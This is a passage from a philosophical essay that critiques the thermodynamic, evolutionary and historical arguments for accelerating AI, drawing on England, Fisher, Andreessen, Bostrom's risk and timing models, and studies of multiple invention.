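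For a given s, the inequality sets the minimum heat a replicator must release to copy itself at given rates. Rearranged, it gives a maximum growth rate for a given amount of heat, which is the closest it comes to supporting e/acc. If two replicators are equally durable and have the same s, the one that releases more heat can in principle grow faster. But this limit doesn't determine how fast either one actually grows, or whether replicators that release more heat will become more common.

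The inequality also allows replicators that fall apart more easily to grow faster. England calculates that copying an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and takes about four years to break down must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole. Experiments suggest that the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts about 30 million years, so the same reaction would have to release at least 16, more than is available. He concludes that one way for a replicator to outcompete others is to be simpler and less durable. Jezos infers that physics favours "greater and smarter civilizations", but the inequality has no term for intelligence and can favour a simple, flimsy molecule over a sturdier one.

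Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general framework but also disputes that the inequality applies to real replicators. If a molecule reverts to its ingredients by itself at a steady rate, the ingredients must sometimes form the molecule by themselves too. Kolchinsky shows that they would have to do so at least as fast as existing molecules make copies. But then the molecules would not really be replicating, since a replicator's presence makes new copies form much faster.

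Real replicators usually decay into something other than their ingredients. *E. coli* bacteria die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, leaving dead bacteria rather than fresh broth. Kolchinsky puts this death rate into the inequality and gets a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division, while England's estimate of the entropy actually produced is about 330 billion. A minimum that low is useless to a biologist. England had instead used the rate of a far rarer event, the breaking of every bond that links the building blocks of the cell's proteins. On that basis, England (2012) concluded in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, an earlier version of the paper, that the bacterium releases less than three times the minimum possible heat. Kolchinsky replies that nobody has ever seen a bacterium decay in that way. He seems to me right about what the rates mean, but his objection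 does not refute the link between irreversibility and entropy.

Jezos's claim about favoured futures draws on a later paper, *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, in which England and his colleagues compare two outcomes for a system that keeps receiving energy from outside. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, goes through the result term by term. All else being equal, the outcome whose history dissipated more work is more probable. But the comparison also depends on the energy of each outcome and how easily each could reverse. Either factor can outweigh the dissipation, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

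The post's example is a tree growing in dark soil. Bare soil turns sunlight into heat about as well as the tree does, so dissipation gives the tree no clear advantage. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the earth and turns it into heat without any life. One commenter objects that the theory might still explain how structures arise in smaller, well-chosen systems. This is a fair point, and the theory may well prove useful in that way, but the claim that some driven systems favour structure is much weaker than the claim that the universe favours civilization.

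The result does not apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, no outside source supplies it with energy. And black holes produce the most entropy. According to *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, dropping a batch of nutrients into a black hole as heavy as a star produces more entropy than any number of generations of bacteria could produce by eating them. A galactic civilization that kept two such black holes from merging, to save an inhabited system, would prevent more entropy than it could produce in billions of years.

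England has been more careful than many of the people who cite him. In a 2015 article, quoted by a commenter under the LessWrong post, he wrote that a driven process sometimes ends in "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", so we cannot assume that dissipation always increases. He also notes that, in physics, the atoms in a bacterium have no more agency than the atoms in the sugar it eats. Self-replication appears only once an observer decides what counts as a copy. Allison Eck, who profiled him for Nautilus, reports that he avoids words like "consciousness" and "information" because they are too loaded. When a character in Dan Brown's novel *Origin* (2017) used his work to argue that science had made God irrelevant, England objected that physics can never address everything that needs saying about human life. He was defending religion rather than discussing e/acc,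 but his objection applies to any attempt to derive a purpose for humanity from his equations.

### Fisher's theorem

Jezos bases the claim that free competition adapts best on a theorem that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. He states it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as the claim that average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness.

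The simplest version concerns strains that breed true and grow at fixed rates. If a strain has growth rate r and makes up a share p of the population, and the average growth rate is m, then its share changes at the rate p(r − m), so strains that grow faster than average gain share. Multiplying each of these changes by r and adding them up gives the rate at which m rises. This equals the sum of p(r − m)², which is the variance in growth rates. Suppose half the bacteria in a dish grow at a rate of 1 per hour and half at a rate of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. As the faster strain takes over, the average approaches 3, and the variance, and with it the rate of improvement, approaches zero.

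Fisher's own theorem is about sexual populations and covers only the part of the variance that offspring reliably inherit. On George Price's 1972 reading, which many biologists now accept, it also describes only the change due to natural selection and leaves out the effects of changes in the environment. Average fitness can therefore fall while selection works as the theorem describes, for instance if a growing population uses up its food supply.

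Jezos is right that selection needs variance, but the theorem does not imply that adding variance makes things better. If we add a third strain that does not grow at all, so that each strain makes up a third of the dish, the variance rises from 1 to about 1.6 and the average growth rate falls from 2 to about 1.3. Moore also pointed out that the fittest are not necessarily the best. For example, trees in a forest compete for light by growing taller, and they can all end up putting more resources into their trunks without getting any more light.

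Even if the theorem applied to economies, it would not clearly favour accelerating AI. Jezos hopes for an archipelago of "network states" with different forms of government, competing for members and capital. A country that builds AI slowly would add to that variety. Selection among societies also requires that one society's failure not spread to the others. If one AI developer's mistake could harm every society, letting each society experiment freely might leave none to select from.

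### From "more probable" to "better"

Even if physics showed that energy-hungry civilizations are more probable, that would not be a reason to pursue one. A physicist who calls an outcome favoured means only that it is likely. Physics favours broken eggs over whole ones in this sense, since eggs often break and never reassemble, but nobody takes this as a reason to drop them. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right that her nutrients will return to the soil, but that does not justify withholding treatment.

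The ambiguity of "ought" can hide the problem. "The train ought to be here by six" is a prediction, while "you ought to visit your mother" is a claim about what you have reason to do. Deriving the first kind of "ought" from thermodynamics does not establish the second. Jezos makes a similar shift when he first writes of converting free energy into entropy and later of converting it into "utility". England's equations contain entropy but not utility, and a civilization could produce a great deal of entropy and very little utility.

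It is also unclear why a thermodynamically favoured outcome would require our help. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that a person thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If we can choose whether to follow the thermodynamic trend, it can't be that strong. Jezos could reply that the trend works through our decisions. But then the probability of the outcome depends partly on what we decide, so we can't use that probability to settle the decision. Similarly, a man who learns that most people in his position get married still has to ask whether he wants to marry.

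If Jezos says instead that we can only hasten the outcome, he needs to show that sooner is better, and thermodynamics does not show this.

### Complexity and consciousness

Some philosophers think we should be more willing to derive values from science. Clément Vidal's *The Beginning and the End* (2013) includes a section on thermodynamical ethics and another called "The Fallacious Naturalistic Fallacy". There is a serious case for deriving values from facts, if it is done well. Our values usually come from the habits of one species at one time. If we are going to draw on facts anyway, we might do better to use the most general and best-tested ones. An ethics based on thermodynamics could apply to machines and extraterrestrials as well as to humans.

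The same physics can be used to support opposite instructions. The idea of "thermoethics" goes back to Robert Freitas, who proposed in the 1970s that living beings should act to minimise the entropy of the universe. Jezos wants us to join a process that maximises it. Both can cite living organisms, which keep their own entropy low by raising the entropy around them. Thermodynamics describes both changes but gives no reason to care about one rather than the other. Vidal himself defines a philosophical speculation as an extrapolation from both scientific knowledge and philosophical principles, and here the principles determine which instruction follows.

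Vidal and the computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that organised complexity has value in itself. This is more plausible than valuing an increase or decrease in entropy, since it explains why burning a library is worse than burning a heap of blank paper. But two equally complex societies might differ in welfare because one of them runs on slave labour. If complexity were all that mattered, neither society would be better than the other. If it is only one of several things that matter, we have to weigh it against the others before we know whether to accelerate anything.

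A better defence of e/acc is that intelligence or consciousness is what has value, and that thermodynamics is only a guide to getting more of it. Many people believe that conscious lives matter. If machines could be conscious and live well, and could vastly outnumber people, that would be a strong reason to build them. The reason would come from the value of their lives, and it would be just as strong if physics made such lives improbable.

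This defence needs premises that Jezos does not establish. He says that "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but not conscious, will lose out because of a thermodynamic disadvantage. He gives no evidence that consciousness confers an advantage, and his own account of capitalism suggests otherwise. Corporations gather enormous resources without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. If success does not require consciousness, competition could fill the galaxy with machines that have no experiences.

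Valuing a large conscious future does not clearly favour speed either. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on a utilitarian view, lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the future could be so long and populous. His figures are speculative. But anyone who defends acceleration by the number of future minds has to accept this kind of calculation, which favours caution whenever going faster even slightly raises the risk of losing that future.

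### Grow or disappear

The defence that probably persuades most people is that whatever stops growing will lose to something that keeps growing, so a society that cares about anything should keep growing to survive. Jezos warns that holding civilization in a "static equilibrium" is a recipe for catastrophe.

There is some truth in this. A society that can't defend itself or cope with a new disease may lose everything it values, and that is a reason to develop some technologies. But growth can destroy populations as well as protect them. In 1944 the United States Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island, off Alaska. By 1963 there were about 6,000. They ate most of the lichen, and after one hard winter only 42 were left. The reason to grow is also derivative, because it depends on the survival of something worth keeping. If a society could outcompete its rivals only by abandoning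 its sick, it might survive but lose what made its survival matter. The argument is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's welcome for non-biological successors. A person who wants humanity to survive does not get what she wants if machines replace us, even though something survives.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, combine the appeal to survival with the appeal to physics. They call the growth of complex systems one of the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe", and say that trying to halt the growth of intelligence contradicts the nature of life. Some of their factual premises are well established: computers give off heat, and erasing a bit of information releases at least a tiny, calculable amount of it. Their premise that open systems naturally evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy is much more contentious. Their claim that systems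 which cease to adapt disappear is plausible, but a society can adapt without using more computation, and can slow one technology without halting all other change. The argument also relies on the evaluative premises that civilization should survive and that more intelligence is better, which the word "imperative" makes sound like part of the physics.

Zhu and Zhu's own recommendations are inconsistent with an imperative to maximise dissipation. They expect AI to save energy at first, by routing ships better and running organisations with less waste, and then to use more and more of it. They sketch four paths for the world's total heat output. On the accelerationist path, society puts all the savings back into AI and runs as close as it can to the most heat the planet can bear. They reject this path because any surprise, such as a large solar flare, could push the system past that limit. They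 prefer to keep total heat at or below today's level. Their argument is more sensible because it treats heat as a cost and survival as the goal.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that people should accept AI as humanity's successor. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that nobody is in a position to decide for humanity as a whole, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. From these four premises he concluded that succession to AI, or to AI-enhanced people, is inevitable. All four are claims of fact, and each is open to dispute. For example, intelligence alone does not guarantee power, because power also depends on what the intelligent beings want and what others let them control.

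Sutton's evaluative claim is that we should be proud. He places AI in a history that runs from dust to stars, planets and life, and now to things that living beings have designed. Each stage did come after the last, but we can still ask whether it was an improvement, as Moore did in criticizing Spencer. Sutton also compares AIs to offspring, whom parents can be glad to see surpass them. The comparison is attractive because we already think that children's lives matter, but most parents would feel differently about offspring who felt nothing or who killed them. In the interview, Sutton said that we can choose whether to celebrate the machines as our offspring or be horrified that they are not us.

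## Does past progress count as evidence for the next technology?

Moore allowed that evolution might have been progress, and one could make the same claim about technology with much better evidence. According to the argument from evidence, the good results of earlier steps are then a sign that the next step in the same direction will be good too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen relies on an argument like this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists problems that people solved with inventions, such as darkness with electric light and pandemics with vaccines. He says that an "upward spiral" of markets and invention has run for hundreds of years, and he wants people to drive it forward deliberately, with AI as the next step.

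Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's manifesto and called it a credo for a religion of progress, which is a fair description of its tone. Andreessen also borrows from Land and lists Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". But his historical argument doesn't depend on their claims about thermodynamics, and some of the history is right.

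### Two centuries of gains

Global life expectancy at birth was about 32 years in 1900, and the United Nations now puts it at about 73. In 1800 more than two in five children died before the age of five, and by 2023 fewer than one in twenty-five did. The share of people living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's current line for extreme poverty, fell from more than two in five in 1990 to about one in ten in 2025. Technology was not the only cause, but it's hard to imagine any of these gains without vaccines, clean water and fertiliser.

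The gains did not always reach the people who worked with the new machines. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticise the assumption that wages rise more or less automatically when machines raise output. English cotton mills multiplied their output from the late eighteenth century, but for decades workers' real wages hardly rose, while hours grew longer and the mills employed small children. Most workers gained only later in the nineteenth century, when railways and other new industries created jobs and workers had won the right to form unions, the vote and public health laws. Some people never gained. After Eli Whitney's cotton gin made it cheap to clean cotton in the 1790s, American planters forced hundreds of thousands of enslaved people to move to the Deep South to grow more of it.

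Some economic historians date the rise in English wages earlier. England's population also nearly doubled between 1801 and 1841, so wages might have fallen without the machines. If so, the machines helped even while wages stayed flat. That is a reasonable defence of the mills, but the handloom weavers still lost their trade.

But if Acemoglu and Johnson are even partly right, the record is evidence about technology combined with unions, votes and factory laws. People also restrained many technologies directly. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and regulators stopped the use of thalidomide in pregnancy. So Andreessen cannot treat the good results as evidence for pursuing AI without restraints. He could reply that some restraints did harm, and he thinks the hostility to nuclear power was perhaps the worst mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He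 may well be right, but to find out we would have to compare deaths from coal smoke with the risks of reactors, and the general record of technology would hardly help.

In a 2022 analysis, the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that the good prevails over the bad. He considers five objections to it, including that people get used to each improvement and that technology is not enough without other changes. He concludes that strong forms of techno-optimism are indefensible, but that a modest form, in which the good result depends partly on what people do, may be defensible.

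The engineer choosing between agents and tools needs to know whether agents would improve the world more than tools would. This is a narrower question than whether the good will prevail, because a technology can be worth having if it improves a world that stays bad on balance. Tools are a new technology too, so two centuries of progress give her some reason to build something rather than nothing, but do not favour agents over tools.

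### What markets know

The economist Friedrich Hayek made a more specific argument in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. No planner could collect everything those people know about their own businesses, but the higher price leads each of them to use that knowledge to save tin. Andreessen draws on Hayek when he calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and says that the people closest to the buyer have the real information.

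The argument, applied to technology, is that whatever spreads is probably useful. Thousands of office managers know things about their offices that the engineer does not. If they try agents and keep paying for them, she learns something about agents in particular that she could not learn from the history of vaccines. The process also responds to faults, since an agent that muddles invoices will lose customers.

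A trend is better evidence when it consists of repeat purchases, but the trend people cite is often in what companies are building. Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering things that nobody knows beforehand. On that account, a hundred companies building agents are still testing whether agents are worth building. Many of them may also be copying one another. If two companies choose agents after careful study and a hundred more follow them, the industry looks unanimous, but its choice rests on two studies. An engineer who joins because of the trend adds no evidence to it. She also fails to use what she knows about her own customers, the kind of knowledge that Hayek wanted markets to use.

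Enthusiasm from investors is weaker evidence still. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that Silicon Valley's philosophies happen to suit people who are making fortunes there. Andreessen may still be right about AI, since people can profit from true beliefs, but his confidence would be stronger evidence if he stood to lose by it.

To answer the charge that only the owners gain, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Andreessen infers that innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But Nordhaus used data on profits and productivity, which leave out most of the harm that nobody pays for. His estimate also covers society as a whole, so it doesn't show who gained.

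Adoption is poor evidence of benefit when a technology harms people other than its users. From the 1920s, drivers bought leaded petrol because it stopped their engines knocking, but the lead in the exhaust damaged children's brains. Anyone who judged by sales would have called it a success for half a century. Adoption is also poor evidence when a product is addictive, because people may keep buying it even though it harms them. In the mid-1960s about two in five American adults smoked. Many wanted to stop, so their purchases were better evidence of craving than of benefit.

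People may also adopt a thing only because others have it. In a 2023 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American students wanted an average of about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it. But they would have paid an average of about $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. So an app can be nearly universal among people who would rather it did not exist. AI agents could spread among law firms in the same way. If one side's agents draft three times as many motions, the other side needs agents to answer them, and both clients pay more for the same chance of winning.

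In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to letting markets guide AI, because competition and profit reward speed over safety. They also point to the rebound effect: when a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of keeping the savings. Cheaper computation per task therefore doesn't indicate that AI will use less energy overall. They cite a review in which about half of the studies were positive about AI's impact on wellbeing and half were negative. The studies were most positive about income, health and cognitive abilities, and most negative about inequality, social relationships and employment. Counting studies is a crude way to measure effects, but this evidence is at least about AI, and it is less favorable than the evidence from sales.

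### Ninety-five gains and five losses

Suppose we ignore all these difficulties and count 100 past technologies. Ninety-five of them each gained the world one unit of wellbeing, and five each lost it L units. The average is

(95 − 5L)/100

which is positive only if L is below 19. If each failure cost 10 units, the average technology gained 0.45. If each cost 100, it lost 4.05. The success rate is 95 per cent in both cases, and we cannot work out L from it. People who point out that most past warnings about technology were false are citing a success rate.

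We can at least try to measure L for past technologies, but the next one may bring a loss larger than any on record. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom agrees with Andreessen that invention's overall effect on humans has been overwhelmingly positive, though he finds its effect on animals harder to judge because of factory farming. But he thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

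Nick Bostrom's main example in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imaginary history in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. In our history, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But nobody knew that when Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. The success of the steam engine and the telegraph had no bearing on how much uranium a bomb would need.

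The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A clean record is some evidence against the risk that a new technology will ruin us. If each one had a 3 per cent chance of doing so, we would get through 100 only about one time in twenty. But at 1 per cent, we would get through more than a third of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence against a risk of that size. Even a 1 per cent risk may be too high. If success gains one unit and failure loses more than 99, a 1 per cent chance of failure makes the gamble a bad one.

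The record of past progress also suffers from survivorship bias. Imagine 1,000 civilizations that each develop 100 technologies, each with a 3 per cent risk of causing extinction. About 48 civilizations would survive, all with perfect records, and their historians would be wrong to conclude that technology is safe. Some philosophers infer that our own survival is no evidence of safety, since we could not have observed anything else. Others reply with John Leslie's story of a man who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. He could not have observed his own death either, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. If this reply is right, our survival is some evidence that the risks were low, but only the modest evidence calculated above.

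Survivorship bias matters less for disasters that leave people alive to record them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. People would usually survive to record such an event, so it is informative that no invention has yet caused one. But the outcome alone may not show how close we came. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think nuclear war was always very unlikely. Both views are consistent with the fact that no war happened, so we have to look at the near misses to decide between them.

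Direct evidence about a technology is usually better than the record of technology in general. Physicists on the wartime bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could spread, rather than counting how many earlier inventions had been harmless. A report that Oppenheimer commissioned found it unreasonable to expect that it would, but still called further work "highly desirable".

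We have less direct evidence about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so we rely more on the record of past technologies. But then we have to say which of those technologies AI resembles. Andreessen compares it to a universal problem solver, and others compare it to nuclear weapons. Someone who cites the rapid growth of AI's abilities can't also assume that AI will be like earlier machines, because that growth is one reason to expect it to be different.

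### The cost of delay

Andreessen also argues that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else, and he calls the deaths caused by delay a form of murder. He is right that delay has victims, and that people who want to slow AI should count them. But "any" is too strong, because delay can also save lives. When a regulator spends a year testing a drug, the wait leads to deaths if the drug works but prevents them if it turns out to be poisonous.

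Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out a more careful version. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, the condition being ordinary disease and ageing, and he considers only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching it carries a probability x of killing everybody at once. Launching now then gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching if

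(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below 97 per cent. That startling figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the 40, the highest acceptable risk drops to 33 per cent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the rate with it, 1/1,400. The best waiting time is

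t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In other words, we should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more expected life than ordinary deaths cost in that year. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If the risk today is 5 per cent, the formula favours launching at once. At 20 per cent it recommends waiting about eight months, and at 50 per cent a little over nine years.

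In a later model, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore often favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full use. If researchers could do the important work on earlier systems, there would be less reason to hurry to build the new one. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work to less scrupulous developers, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

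Much depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's 2003 case for accepting very long delays included people who might live in the far future, but these models leave them out. In his preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that judging which timeline is best overall would require considering other important factors. One commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison in favour of acceleration anyway.

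Even for people alive now, life expectancy can't be all that matters. Bostrom notes that x could instead stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, a launch would then be worthwhile even if it was certain to kill 96 per cent of people, provided the rest got 1,400 years each, since the average would be 56 years rather than 40. Hardly anyone would accept that. Bostrom also considers how the best timing differs between groups, and he adds a model in which extra years matter less the more of them people have. That assumption justifies more caution, but fairly short delays are still often best.

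Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risks of deploying advanced AI against the background risks of waiting, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He and Bostrom both care about the survival of people alive today, so they can't settle their disagreement by pointing to the trend in AI. They would need to agree about how dangerous AI is and how much good it would do.

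The trend does not appear in Bostrom's formula either. It might help estimate when superintelligence will be possible, but the reason to hurry is the deaths that superintelligence could prevent. Those deaths would be just as bad if AI progress stalled next year. And if biologists found a way to stop ageing without AI, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safer system, as Bostrom points out, even if AI kept improving as fast as before.

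The engineer could apply the same reasoning to her agents, but she would have to show that they save lives. An agent that handles invoices does not obviously bring any cure closer. Andreessen would say that it makes the economy richer and that a richer economy pays for medicine. That may be true, but her tools might make the economy richer too.

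## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

Andreessen urges people to drive technology forward and seems to assume that it might otherwise stop. Barnett and colleagues think people could not stop it even if they tried. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Barriers delay the water, but it eventually reaches the bottom. They argue that whatever we choose now, people will develop much the same technologies, in a similar order and by similar means.

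They give four kinds of evidence. New technologies depend on earlier ones. Inventors often come up with the same thing independently at about the same time. Societies that developed apart ended up with similar tools and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met people who had irrigation, currency and tax officials, after more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe. And governments have failed to keep out technologies that gave large advantages nothing else could supply. If all this is right, the engineer's choice between agents and tools will hardly affect which the world gets. Whether that would give her a reason to build agents is a separate question.

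### What has to come first

Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Such dependence rules out some histories but leaves many others open. Suppose there are four inventions still to come: the lens, the telescope, the steam engine and the railway. The telescope needs the lens, and the railway needs the steam engine. The four could arrive in 24 orders, six of which meet both constraints. With more inventions, the number of possible orders grows very fast. An article in Asterisk describes a historical "tech tree" of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with about 1,700 recorded connections between them, or little more than one per technology. The tree is unfinished, but its maker doesn't think anyone could use it to work out what the next big technology will be.

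Inventions do not always follow soon after their prerequisites. Hourglasses need blown glass, which people in the Middle East could make about 2,000 years ago, and water clocks, which work on the same principle, are much older. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks.

To find out how typical such delays are, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of industry, asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each of 166 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 first became possible. According to the extract in (Roughly) Daily, 90 per cent appeared within 50 years of when they would have been straightforward to make, as did every invention after 1900. Eight were delayed by more than 1,000 years. These are a language model's guesses, and the list leaves out anything that people could have made but never did.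 Still, they suggest that inventors now take most opportunities within decades. More recently, according to Barnett and colleagues, enough computing power to train GPT-4 existed by about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

This pattern is less like a law than it can seem. If the hourglass came late, the reason may be that Europe first needed sailors who wanted one. But counting demand and money as prerequisites makes it nearly a truism that technologies appear when their prerequisites are in place, and people have some control over what they demand and pay for.

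### Inventors who duplicate each other

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. At least six men, for example, claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected about 260 cases and went further, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Merton (1963) added that historians, lawyers, inventors and Marxists had all noticed the pattern "time and again".

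Merton had a good reason for discounting single discoveries. A scientist who learns that somebody has beaten her to a result usually drops the work, so nobody hears of the duplicate. But his proposal is hard to test, because discoveries made by two people support it and those made by one person count as duplicates cut short. A list of duplicates can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show how many discoveries had no duplicate.

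Researchers have since tried to measure how often people independently make the same discovery, and Clancy reviews their work in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of American scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists usually deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, so others can later see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins. The rate for American patents seems to be far lower. Until 2013 the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, about one for every 5,000 patents.

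Suppose a scientist abandons an idea, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, that falls to 12 per cent. Clancy offers the 10 per cent figure only as an illustration, but he has evidence that important ideas attract more people. Papers on proteins that two teams had studied gained 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. He concludes that the main body of knowledge would survive the loss of any one discoverer, but much of the detail would not.

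Potter's own count, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, supports this. Of about 190 major inventions between 1800 and 1970, he found that 105 had some parallel effort, even if it was only a workable description. In 72 cases, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Barnett and colleagues are right that duplication is common among inventions that changed the world. But Potter found no parallel for about 85 of the inventions, and he admits that he can't always tell whether two inventions were independent.

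Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, draws a bolder conclusion in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases and found that the number of people who made each discovery followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern typical of rare chance events. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already illustrated the pattern with a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples get one hand, 264 get two or more, and 368 get none. If inventors were interchangeable in this way, they would miss more than a third of the discoveries within reach. Somebody might pick those apples later, though, and real inventors can often see where the biggest ones are.

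Wars provide another test, because they cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, Clancy reports, citations to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' papers grew less alike every year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. If research could develop in only one way, the separated groups' work would have stayed more similar.

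When two people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, it is good evidence that neither was essential to the timing. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, so the world would have lost little time if either had died young. But both men lived in industrial countries with electric generators, patents and buyers for cheap metal. Their case doesn't show what would have happened without these shared conditions, and we would need to know that to judge whether a law or an international agreement could have prevented the process from being developed.

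Inventors who reach the same idea independently may also design it differently, as Kelly accepts. Six wartime teams independently found the formula for a nuclear chain reaction, but they wrote it differently, and only two used it in their experiments. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases. According to Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better in a bulb others had developed. Kelly thinks the general concept of an electric bulb was inevitable but the particular bulb was not. How people use an invention may be even less fixed than its design. From 1893, subscribers in Budapest used the telephone to listen to news and concerts.

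For the engineer, a lot then depends on what counts as the concept. If it is software that does office work, agents and tools are two designs for it, and she has no historical reason to think that either was bound to win. Barnett and colleagues would reply that agents, unlike tools, can work without a person. But that is an argument about competition, and the number of people who invented the telephone has little bearing on it.

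### Societies that developed apart

People in Southeast Asia and the Americas each invented the blowgun and the same odd way of holding it, with the hands close to the mouth. Kelly also compares the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations appeared in different parts of the world. The sequences for Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia with Australia had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the Americas lowered it to 0.85.

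Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The list contains only innovations that appeared in at least three regions, so it leaves out anything unique to one region. People and ideas could also pass between Africa and Eurasia, so the sequences there may not be independent. And any two sequences that begin with simple stone tools and end with things much harder to make will correlate strongly. Kelly has good evidence that people usually do easy things before hard ones, but not that every society follows the same path.

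Drago gives examples of societies that did not invent, use or keep a technology. People in ancient Mexico knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but never used it to carry goods. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complicated again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Knowledge of how to make Roman concrete was lost for well over a thousand years. People in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never invented the state and coordinated in other ways.

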